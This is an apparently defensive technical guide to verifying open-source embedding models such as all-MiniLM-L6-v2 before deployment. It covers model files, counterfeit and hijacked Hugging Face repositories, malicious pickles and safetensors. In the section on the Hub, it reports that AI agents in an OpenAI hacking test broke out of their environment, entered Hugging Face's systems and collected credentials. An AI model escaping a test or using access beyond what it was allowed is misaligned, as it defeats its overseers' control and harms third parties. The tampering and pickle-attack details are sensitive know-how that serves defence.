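# Verifying the Integrity of Open-Source Embedding Models Before Deployment

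## What a downloaded embedding model contains

An embedding model is a machine-learning model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding or a vector. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. Most teams download an embedding model instead of training one. The download is a folder of files that somebody else made, which a program on the team's own machine loads to produce vectors.

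Sentence Transformers is the main open-source Python library for using embedding models. Nils Reimers started it in 2019, and Hugging Face now maintains it. Hugging Face also runs the Hub, a public site for sharing models, where each model has its own version-controlled folder, called a repository. The example throughout is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small English model whose repository belongs to the library's account, sentence-transformers.

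### Texts as vectors

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

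all-MiniLM-L6-v2 does this with 384 numbers per text. Reimers and Aarsen (2026), in *sentence-transformers 6.3.0*, the page for the library's November release, give a short example. "The weather is lovely today." and "It's so sunny outside!" share hardly a word, yet their similarity is 0.6660. A third sentence, "He drove to the stadium.", scores 0.1046 against the first and 0.1411 against the second.

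A semantic search engine embeds every document once, stores the vectors, then embeds each query and returns the documents with the nearest vectors. Many chatbots use the same step in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program finds passages close to the user's question and adds them to the chatbot's prompt, so a bad vector means an answer based on the wrong passages. Duplicate detection flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The training data of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 suits it to duplicate detection. A copy of the model card on Hugging Face lists 304,525 examples drawn from the titles of duplicate questions on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites.

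In all of these systems, one program passes the vectors to another without anyone inspecting them. Inspection would not help much, because a wrong vector, like a correct one, is a list of 384 plausible numbers.

Many systems depend on this model. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* analysed the Hub's 3,000 most-downloaded models as of July 9, 2026. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 came first, with 255.4 million downloads in the previous 30 days. Sentence Transformers models accounted for roughly 750 million, or 26.8%, of the sample's 2.81 billion downloads. Aarsen (2025), the library's maintainer, put its 30-day total at over 270 million in October 2025.

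As Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains, these figures count requests for certain files, and the choice of files differs between libraries. They don't measure the number of users or working systems, and an automated test that fetches the model fifty times a day can add fifty downloads. Hugging Face's October 2025 figure of more than a million unique users a month is a better count of people.

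The number of models is less clear. Reimers and Aarsen put it at over 15,000, but Hugging Face had announced over 16,000 a year earlier. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, four types of model share the library's tag on the Hub, and not all of them produce one vector per text, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Hugging Face's *Models* listed about 3.2 million models across the whole Hub in autumn 2026.

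### The folder, file by file

A Sentence Transformers model is a chain of steps, which the library calls modules. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has three. The first, Transformer, is the neural network. It takes text that the tokenizer has split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector for each token. Pooling then merges the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, and Normalize scales that vector to length 1.

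Sentence Transformers' *Creating Custom Models*, a guide in the library's documentation, lists the files that appear when a user saves this model:

| File or folder | What it controls | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | The weights: the trained numbers that determine what the network computes | Anything from slight noise to planted behaviour |
| tokenizer.json, tokenizer_config.json | How text splits into tokens, and which number stands for each token | The network receives different words from the ones the user typed |
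| config.json | The shape of the network, such as its width and number of layers | A wrong width usually stops loading; a lower layer count can drop the last layers and still load |
| modules.json | Which steps run, in what order, and which Python class carries out each | A step disappears, or other code takes its place |
| 1_Pooling/config.json | How token vectors become one vector | Different vectors of the same size |
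| 2_Normalize | Nothing: the folder is empty, because the step has no settings | None |
| sentence_bert_config.json | Settings for the Transformer step | Long texts lose their endings, or the network's output goes to the wrong place |
| config_sentence_transformers.json | Prompts, the similarity function, library versions | Extra words in front of every text, or different scores |
| README.md | Documentation for people | No effect on vectors, though users do copy code from it |

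In a 2024 listing, the Hugging Face repository for *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* contains the same weights in several formats: model.safetensors, pytorch_model.bin, a TensorFlow file, a Rust file and a folder for ONNX, a format that many programs can run. The safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of their layout. The .bin file is a pickle, Python's format for saved objects, and reading it can run code. The repository also includes a training script, train_script.py, which does not run when the model is loaded.

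Weights make up nearly all of the model's size. The model has 22.7 million of them at four bytes each, which accounts for the 90.9 megabytes of model.safetensors. The four main settings files in the top folder of that listing total only 1,130 bytes, but an edit to them can change every vector without changing a byte of the weights file.

The settings file specifies the pooling method, which turns a text's token vectors into a single vector. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses mean pooling, which averages the token vectors. Another common method, CLS pooling, keeps only the vector of the first token, a marker that the tokenizer puts at the start of each text. If a text has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), mean pooling gives (0.33, 0.67) and CLS pooling gives (1, 0). The cosine similarity between those two results is only 0.45. Changing one word in the settings file switches the model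 from mean pooling to CLS pooling. The model still loads without an error and returns 384 numbers, but it wasn't trained to use CLS pooling. If a company embedded its documents before the change and its queries after it, its search engine would be comparing vectors produced by different methods.

Tokenizer changes can be more selective. Each token's number points to a row in a table inside the weights, which gives the network its starting information about the word. If someone swapped the numbers for "approved" and "rejected" in tokenizer.json, a search for approved loans would tend to return rejected ones. Text containing neither word would get the same vector as before, so a test on sentences about the weather, for example, would not detect the swap.

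An ordinary mismatch between a tokenizer and its input text can produce badly wrong embeddings without raising an error. PyTorchKR's *NeuML, 파라미터 840개부터 시작하는 초소형 검색 임베딩 모델 Atto 공개* (2026), an article from a Korean developer community, describes tests of Atto, a family of very small embedding models with an English-only tokenizer. The tokenizer turned every Korean word into the same "unknown" token, so three different Korean sentences got identical vectors, with a cosine similarity of 1.0.

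Prompts are short strings that go in front of a text before the model embeds it. In the same article, one Atto model takes "query: " before searches and "document: " before documents. It scored 0.6074 with both prompts and 0.5136 without them on SciFact, a benchmark for searching scientific papers. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has empty prompts, but someone who could edit config_sentence_transformers.json could add a default one, which the library would then put in front of the texts it embeds.

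Length limits are easy to miss because the model can cut text without a warning. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reads at most 256 tokens and drops the rest, according to a copy of the model on Hugging Face. Anyone may propose edits to a public repository, and one proposal on Hugging Face changes the limit in sentence_bert_config.json to 512. The proposal is not malicious, but it would change the vectors of long documents and leave those of short ones the same. Lowering the limit to 16 would make the model ignore all but the first dozen or so words of every document.

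Removing Normalize from modules.json would not affect a system that computes cosine similarity, because the formula already divides by the vectors' lengths. Many systems skip that division and use the plain product a · b, which is faster and gives the same answer as long as every vector has length 1. In those systems, removing Normalize would tend to make texts with longer vectors rank higher, whatever they were about.

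A model's output also depends on the software that runs it. According to Sentence Transformers, older versions of Transformers, the library that runs the network, may silently ignore an option the model relies on, so that it "quietly differs from the one that the author trained". Authors can guard against this by listing the required versions in config_sentence_transformers.json. But saving a model does not write that list, so if someone loads a model and saves it again, the new copy lacks the list unless they add it by hand.

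### From a name to a first vector

A user normally sees none of these files. They call SentenceTransformer("sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2") and have a working model a few seconds later. To load it, the library takes the following steps, most of which involve trusting something.

1. It looks for the name on disk. According to Sentence Transformers' *SentenceTransformer*, the reference page for this call, a matching local path comes first, and the library turns to the Hub only if there is none. A folder of the same name in the program's working directory therefore replaces the real model. The user is trusting whoever can write there.

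2. It downloads the files. The user can pass a revision, meaning a branch, a tag or a commit (one recorded state of the repository). With no revision, the library takes the current state of the main branch, so the same line of code can fetch different files next month. Here the user trusts the Hub and everyone with permission to change that repository.

3. It stores the files in a cache, a local folder that later loads can reuse. The cache_folder argument sets its location, and local_files_only=True keeps the library from downloading anything. On a shared server, the people who can write to the cache may be quite a different group from the people who can write to the repository.

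4. It checks any version requirements in config_sentence_transformers.json and stops with an error if the machine does not meet them. This happens before it reads any weights. It protects against honest mismatches only, since an attacker who can edit the file can delete the requirements.

5. It reads modules.json and prepares the Python class for each step. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2 all three classes are part of the library. A modules.json file can also point to custom code, Python files that come with the model or sit in another repository, and the library refuses to run these unless the user has set trust_remote_code=True.

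6. It builds the network that config.json describes and fills it with weights, from model.safetensors if that file is present. A user who passes backend="onnx" gets the weights in the onnx folder instead. Someone who has carefully checked model.safetensors and then runs the ONNX version has checked the wrong file.

7. The user calls encode with a sentence. The tokenizer cuts it up, the network computes the token vectors, pooling averages them, Normalize scales the average, and 384 numbers come out.

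A model may still load if modules.json is missing. For a plain Transformers model of this type, Sentence Transformers adds mean pooling by default but no Normalize step. Vectors from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would then have the correct direction but would not be scaled to unit length.

In this sequence, the library never compares the files with a reference the user has chosen. It uses any files that are readable and compatible with each other.

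### Integrity, authenticity and safety

Comparing a model's files with a reference before deployment can test their integrity, meaning that they are unchanged from the reference, and their authenticity, meaning that they come from the publisher whose name they carry.

Integrity and authenticity can fail independently. Suppose someone copies all-MiniLM-L6-v2, swaps two words in the tokenizer, and uploads the result under an account name that looks official. A user who downloads that copy can receive every byte exactly as the uploader left it, so the files have integrity relative to the counterfeit repository, but they are not the model the user wanted. Now suppose a team downloads the genuine model, and a faulty disk or a careless colleague alters a file in the cache. The source was authentic, but the files on disk no longer match what the publisher released.

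These checks often use digests and signatures. A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a hash function such as SHA-256, used to identify the exact contents of a file. A signature is data that proves that the holder of a particular key or identity approved particular contents. A digest is only as trustworthy as its source, because a counterfeiter who supplies both the model and the digest can make them match.

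Neither tool can show whether the publisher's own model is safe to use. The model card for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gives a total of 1,170,060,424 training examples, from sources that include Stack Exchange, WikiHow and Quora, and no one has read them all. If someone had planted text among them to create a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger), the publisher could have released the model in good faith, and every digest would match and every signature would be valid. A genuine copy of an English-only model would also pass these checks, even though it is unsuitable for Korean search.

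## How altered or counterfeit models reach users

A model such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 passes through up to five places between its publisher and the service that uses it where someone could alter or replace it. The access an attacker needs and the check a user should run differ at each place.

| Place | What an attacker needs | What the user sees | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account | A password or access token, or a harmful edit that the publisher accepts | The usual name, with a new commit | A pinned commit, an earlier digest, or a signature whose key the attacker lacks |
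| Repository name | A free account with a similar or abandoned name | A name that looks right, or one that is exactly right | A look at who owns the account; for an abandoned name, a pinned commit or a signature |
| The Hub | Write access to Hugging Face's own systems | Nothing unusual | A digest or signature kept outside the Hub |
| Company mirror | Write access to the mirror, or control of whatever it copies | The company's own internal address | A comparison with the publisher's digests |
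| Local cache or shared disk | Permission to write to one folder | Nothing, because no download takes place | Fresh digests, computed just before loading |

Anyone can open an account on the Hub, so an attacker can exploit names without breaking into anything. Most of the cases below work this way.

### The publisher's account

Publishers can upload files from a program with an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who obtains a token with write permission can put a new version of a model into the real repository. Users who load the main branch then receive that version under the model's usual name.

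Access tokens often leak because their owners accidentally publish them. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the security firm Lasso Security found exposed tokens in December 2023 that gave access to more than 600 accounts, including those of Google, Meta and Microsoft. This left the accounts open to attack, but it isn't evidence that anyone replaced a model.

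The same article describes an attack that needs no token from the publisher. The Hub has a bot that converts weights to the safetensors format and proposes the result to the model's owner. Researchers built a malicious model that let them impersonate this bot. An attacker could have used this method to send changes to any repository that trusted the bot and replace the models there.

A counterfeit model can also steal the credentials for a later attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog, a software supply-chain company, found on November 24. A new account had published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine where it was made and posted its operator's secrets to the Hub. Hugging Face disabled all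 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. But if such a program ran on a model publisher's laptop, it might well collect a token that would let an attacker change the publisher's models.

Hugging Face has made stolen tokens less useful. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company removed tokens shared across whole organizations after an earlier intrusion into Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. This made it easier to trace who had done what. The company also improved its detection of leaked tokens so that it could cancel them.

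Sometimes the attacker publishes the model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub that found five malicious language models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. In the main campaign, the attacker first hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model files, then later edited the chat template, a pattern the software applies to every prompt, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan. Someone who tried the model before that edit would not have seen the command.

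Pinning a commit protects a user from later edits, but not from malware already in the pinned version. A changed digest does not prove tampering, because a legitimate update also changes the digest. A signature can show who approved an update, provided that the publisher keeps the signing key where someone with a stolen access token cannot reach it.

### Look-alike names

Copying a model is easier than breaking into its publisher's account. An attacker could register an account called sentence-transformer and upload a folder named all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so that the model's name in a line of code would differ from the real one only by the missing "s" in "sentence-transformers".

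While scanning more than 500,000 models on the Hub, the security company Protect AI found accounts posing as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several of them hosted models with malicious code. Hugging Face gives verified organizations a badge on its website, but visitors can easily overlook a missing badge. A program that downloads a model by name gets no indication of whether the organization is verified.

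Popularity is a poor substitute for the badge. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the top trending on the Hub, with over 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) identified it as a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The repository had a nearly word-for-word copy of the real model card and a Python file that downloaded credential-stealing malware on Windows machines. A count of 200,000 would look suspiciously low for a model as popular as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but a user looking for a new or obscure model wouldn't know what count to expect.

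### The counterfeit Qwen2 models

In September 2026 an attacker began a campaign using malicious repositories that posed as small test models of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security traced 31 such repositories to seven Hub accounts. The attacker targeted owners of graphics-card servers who run models through Xinference or GPUStack. An administrator might load a tiny test model just to check whether a new server works, without caring much who made it.

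The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a script instead of a neural network. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also removed rival miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The script ran only if the user had set trust_remote_code=True, and the Hub's automatic scanners did not flag it.

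Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing platform, removed the linked accounts after complaints. Within days, 19 more repositories appeared. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the sealed-off environment where many servers run programs, and take over the server. When Antipov's article came out on October 31, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

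By October 28, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads. Pluto warned that this is not the number of infected servers. One server can account for many downloads, and a user who left trust_remote_code off could download the script without running it. (Düzgün's title, by contrast, turns 2,428 downloads into "victims".)

The attacker's earnings also suggest fewer infections than downloads. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 18 cents per download of qwen2-tiny. Some infections were brief. Pluto saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

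*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier, cruder counterfeit, a repository that had been on the Hub for three days in March and had 108 downloads. Instead of weights, it contained a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. Even the weights of a small model like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are thousands of times larger, so checking the file size would have exposed the counterfeit.

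### Abandoned names

A user can also type the right name and get the wrong model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, shows how this happens. When someone deletes an account on the Hub, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model's name, and every program that still requests that name will receive the new files.

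If the original owner deletes the account, programs that request the model fail until somebody takes the name, and the failure warns users. A takeover is harder to notice after a transfer. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to its own account and deletes the old account. The Hub redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so everything keeps working. But if an attacker registers the old account name and recreates a model there, the attacker's files take priority over the redirect, without any change to users' code or interruption in service.

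Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, which lets customers deploy models directly from the Hub. They looked for models that Google listed as verified but whose author's account no longer existed. They registered one of those account names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, and gained access to the container in which Vertex AI ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

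They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose names anyone could claim. Some of these references were in places such as default settings and example notebooks, which a security review can easily miss. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI's customers, but a script on a team's own server still downloads whatever the Hub hosts under that name.

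Nobody can claim the name sentence-transformers while the library's account exists. The risk of someone else claiming an account name is greater for a specialized embedding model from a start-up or research group that has since closed or merged. A team can check for this risk by looking up each model it uses. If the model redirects to a different account and the original account no longer exists, anyone can claim the old name. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a specific commit, or scanning and verifying the model and then copying it to storage that the team controls.

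### The Hub

In all the attacks so far, the attacker uses the Hub as an ordinary customer would. An intruder with write access to Hugging Face's systems might be able to change a model without accessing its publisher's account. An intruder got partway to doing this in July 2026.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset. Two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing let the attacker, a system of AI agents, run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then took control of the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). They had broken out of a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI believed they were looking for solutions to the test.

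Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. A search that finds no tampering is weaker evidence than a comparison of every file with a known good copy.

The company's technical report of July 27 gave more detail, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarizes the main findings. The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days. They accessed a small set of source-code repositories, obtained write permissions, and read a stored secret that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorized code change or package that had shipped through its software supply chain, but as Dubach points out, this does not mean the agents lacked write access.

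No models are known to have been altered in this intrusion, and there are good reasons to think none were. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and agents searching for test solutions had little to gain from changing an embedding model. Still, most users have to rely on the company's account. A team that had recorded its model's digest before July could download the same commit again and compare digests. Without an earlier record, a new digest would only identify what the Hub is serving now.

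Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens. If the agents had copied a publisher's token and the publisher ignored this advice, the publisher could have remained exposed after the company fixed its own flaws.

### Mirrors and other catalogues

Many companies don't let their servers contact the Hub. They keep approved models on an internal mirror, or use a proxy that fetches files on request and stores them. This protects them from later changes at the source, but a bad copy stays in place after Hugging Face has removed the original.

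Public catalogues can also keep offering a malicious model after another site has disabled it. By November 29, 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from Düzgün's scan, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the malicious files still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models, where the page showed 173 downloads. To identify the file without downloading it, KIberblick requested the model's manifest, which lists the model's files and their digests. The file's SHA-256 digest matched that of the known malicious file. A company can search its own mirror in the same way when someone publishes the digest of a bad model.

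Other catalogues can also distribute models under reused names. Saraf and Balassiano found vulnerable models on Kaggle, a data-science site that offers thousands of models from the Hub. Users of such a catalogue may not know that the files came from the Hub.

The mirror's own software may have flaws too. The OpenAI agents in the July incident got out of their test environment and onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that companies use as a package proxy. Willison (2026) notes that a later release of Artifactory lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. An attacker who could write to a company's proxy could replace a model for every server that relies on it, and each server would download the replacement from an address its administrators trust.

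### The local cache or shared disk

Once a model has been downloaded, an attacker needs only write access to its cache folder to alter it. On a shared server, a colleague, an automated job or any program running under the same user account could have that access. Sentence Transformers does not check cached files, so even pinning a commit does not guarantee that the files on disk still match the ones downloaded.

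None of the attacks above started in a cache, but the Qwen2 malware could have been used to alter cached models. A script that takes over a server can reach everything on it, including genuine models that the owner downloaded months earlier. Pluto advised victims to look for signs of compromise and replace any credentials on the machine, because removing the miner might leave the attacker another way in. It would make sense to replace the cached models too, or to compare them with digests stored on a machine the attacker couldn't reach.

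### Cases involving embedding models

None of the malicious models named in these cases was an embedding model. The counterfeits mostly imitated language models, which are better known and attract owners of powerful servers. The attackers wanted computing time, passwords or control of a machine, and the type of model mattered only as a way to attract victims.

Most of their methods would work with an embedding model. Attacks that use look-alike or abandoned names depend only on the account/model format, which every model on the Hub shares, and a stolen token works whatever the repository contains. Sentence Transformers has the same trust_remote_code setting that the Qwen2 campaign relied on. The pickle trick from March could also work, since many embedding models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, have been available as pickles.

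The chat-template attack does not work with embedding models, because they return numbers and so cannot print a command for a user or a coding agent to run. An attacker could still hide a trojan at the end of an embedding model's weights file, but would need another way to get it unpacked.

A counterfeit embedding model could also be harder to notice than the ones in these cases. The fake Qwen2 model contained no neural network, and its miner put a load on the server that an administrator could see. A working copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with an altered tokenizer would run at normal speed and never contact an outside server.

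## Weights files that run code, and formats that do not

The repository for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 offers the same weights in both model.safetensors and pytorch_model.bin. A program reads model.safetensors by copying numbers into memory, but to read pytorch_model.bin it carries out instructions chosen by whoever made the file, and those instructions can call Python functions. The security policy (*SECURITY.md*) of PyTorch, the library that runs most of these networks, warns that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

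The instructions are in pickle files, which are still common on the Hub. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickles. Repositories with a pickle had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, but that figure overstates the danger because about 1.7 billion were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which many programs would have loaded instead. The other 400 million or so were from repositories with only pickles.

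### How a pickle runs

Pickle saves an object as a list of steps that another program can follow to rebuild it. *Never a dill moment*, an article from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a pickle file as a compiled program for a very small virtual machine inside Python.

The machine uses a stack, a pile of values that it adds and removes at the top. To rebuild the list [1, "2"], it puts an empty list on the stack, then the number 1, then the text "2", and moves both items into the list. When it reaches the STOP instruction, the value on top of the stack is the result. The machine has no instructions for loops, conditions or arithmetic.

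A pickle file can import any Python function by name and call it. Legitimate files need both abilities to rebuild anything more complicated than lists and numbers. An attacker can use them to import exec, which runs any text as a Python program, and pass it a program of any length. Even an import without a call can be dangerous, because Python runs a module's code when it first imports the module.

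The author of a class can choose which function pickle will call by writing a method named `__reduce__`. The method returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file when it saves the object, and makes the call when it loads the file. The following class uses this to print a line:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("Hello from the file",)

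data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())   # save: prints nothing
result = pickle.loads(data)       # load: prints the line
print(result)                     # prints None
```

The saved data is a few dozen bytes long. Apart from some bookkeeping, these are its instructions:

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "builtins" | Adds a piece of text | "builtins" |
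| SHORT_BINUNICODE "print" | Adds another | "builtins", "print" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both texts, imports the function they name and adds it | the function print |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "Hello from the file" | Adds the text to print | print, "Hello from the file" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of arguments | print, ("Hello from the file",) |
| REDUCE | Calls print, so the line appears on the screen, and adds the value that print returns | None |
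| STOP | Returns the top value to the program that called pickle.loads | (finished) |

The line appears at REDUCE, before pickle.loads returns. If the file were a model, a check on the loaded model would come too late to prevent the call. The file contains only the name of the function and the text to print, not the class Greeting, so it would work on any machine with Python.

This example returns None, so someone expecting a model would notice that something was wrong. Trail of Bits showed how to avoid that with Fickling, its tool for inspecting and editing pickles. They inserted a call that printed "Hello World!" into a pickle of a short list. Loading the edited file printed the greeting and then returned the complete list, as before. A model edited in this way would also still work when loaded.

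The inserted code could also change the weights while they load, and Trail of Bits point out that the change could depend on the time of day, the machine's name or its IP address. An embedding model could then return correct vectors on a test machine and altered ones in production, even though the file and its digest are the same on both.

### Inside pytorch_model.bin

The endings .bin, .pt and .pth are conventions for files that PyTorch's torch.save function produces. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, such a file has by default been an uncompressed ZIP archive since version 1.6.0. The archive contains:

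- data.pkl, the pickle
- data/, a folder with the raw numbers, one file for each block of them
- byteorder and version, two short notes about how the file was saved

Nearly all of an embedding model's bytes are in the data folder, which contains no instructions. The instructions are in data.pkl. They name each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) and call a PyTorch function that rebuilds it from its block in the data folder. To add malicious code, an attacker only has to edit data.pkl, which is a small fraction of the download.

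Harmless PyTorch files also import and call functions. Whether a file is harmful depends on which functions it calls, and pickle scanners mostly judge those functions by name.

### Malicious weights files on the Hub

In February 2025 the software-security company ReversingLabs described two models on the Hub that opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. Their names, glockr1/ballr7 and a long string of zeros under the account who-r-u0000, were unlikely to fool anyone, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a method than a campaign. The models were packed with 7z instead of ZIP, so torch.load could not open them. A victim would have had to unpack the archive and load the pickle some other way.

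Both pickles were broken. The harmful call was at the beginning, and a fault soon afterwards kept the rest from loading. To find out whether a broken pickle is still dangerous, ReversingLabs made a harmless one that wrote a text file to disk, then inserted a single invalid byte just before STOP. Loading it ended in an error, but only after the text file had been written. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the whole file is valid. A model that fails to load may therefore have already run its harmful code, and an engineer who tries again would run it a second time. Hugging Face removed the two models less than a day after ReversingLabs reported them.

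Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes files that downloaded further malware. A suspicious account had uploaded several .pth files to the Hub, two of them only 495 bytes long. When a victim loaded one of these with torch.load, it fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. Another, wsc.pth, fetched the main program from the same Hugging Face repository, so the victim's machine would have contacted an address that many companies allow. The program was built with VShell, a remote-control tool made for security testing, and connected to its operator through a Cloudflare service that hid the operator's server. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 examined them.

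### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch guards against such files with the `weights_only` option of `torch.load`. When it is on, PyTorch reads the pickle with its own restricted loader, which never imports anything. If the file names a function or class that isn't on an allowlist, the loader stops with an error. The original allowlist, in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, had simple types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's types for holding weights. If someone saved the Greeting example with `torch.save`, the restricted loader would stop at the name `print` before anything was printed.

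PyTorch added the option in version 1.13 but left it off by default. The developers warned from version 2.4 that the default would change, and they turned the option on by default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki explained the change by citing a ByteDance intern who had attacked the company's training clusters, partly by putting code into model checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training). A rule against downloading models from strangers would not have stopped an attack like that.

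The restricted loader has had serious flaws. In April 2025, the GitHub Advisory Database published one that let a file run code even with weights_only=True (*PyTorch*, 2025). The database rated it critical. It affected every version up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The flaw exposed even careful users who had turned the option on themselves because PyTorch's documentation had called it safe.

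Ji'an Zhou, who found that flaw, also found another. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published in January, the restricted loader did not check some instructions properly. A file could apply the instruction for filling a dictionary to something that was not a dictionary, or declare more or less data than the archive contained. Either could corrupt the program's memory, and an attacker might be able to use that to run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed this.

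| PyTorch version | What torch.load does with a pickle |
|---|---|
| Before 1.13 | Runs any function the file names |
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | The same, unless the caller sets weights_only=True, and a malicious file can get around that |
| 2.6.0 until 2.10.0 | Uses the allowlist by default, but with the memory flaw |
| 2.10.0 and later | Uses the allowlist by default, with both flaws fixed |

Many machines run old versions. *CVE-2026-24747*, a page in the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian, lists PyTorch 2.6.0 and 1.13.1, the versions packaged in two Debian releases, as vulnerable to the 2026 flaw. A team that installs PyTorch from its operating system's packages can easily get a version it would not have chosen.

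Even with both flaws fixed, PyTorch's developers warn that a file may still crash the program or exhaust its memory, and that undiscovered memory errors are possible.

The allowlist also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues sampled popular repositories that had only pickles and managed to examine 1,426 of them. In 219 (15.4%), at least one file used a function or class outside the allowlist, often from a common library such as NumPy. PyTorch's error message suggests either adding the missing name to the allowlist or setting weights_only=False. Both are reasonable for a file from a trusted source, but the message appears when someone is trying to get a model working, and setting weights_only=False takes a few seconds. Kellas and colleagues found that some library maintainers had turned the protection off for all their users to keep older models working.

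PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that made a model and generates an allowlist of functions for that library. It loaded 79.8% of 252 benign models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. An attacker can still use the functions on such an allowlist, and some unusual combination of them might do harm.

An administrator who can't edit every program on a server can set the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1, which forces every call to torch.load to use the restricted loader, even calls that pass weights_only=False. It is also worth checking that TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD is unset, because it restores the old default for calls that don't specify weights_only.

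### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format for storing weights without executable code. The first eight bytes of a file give the header's length as a whole number. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the tensors' values.

The following complete file is 72 bytes long and contains one tensor, called w, with the numbers 0.5 and −1:

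| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | The header is 56 bytes long (38 in hexadecimal, lowest byte first) |
| 8–63 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` and two spaces | w has two 32-bit numbers, in bytes 0 to 8 of the data |
| 64–67 | 00 00 00 3F | 0.5 |
| 68–71 | 00 00 80 BF | −1 |

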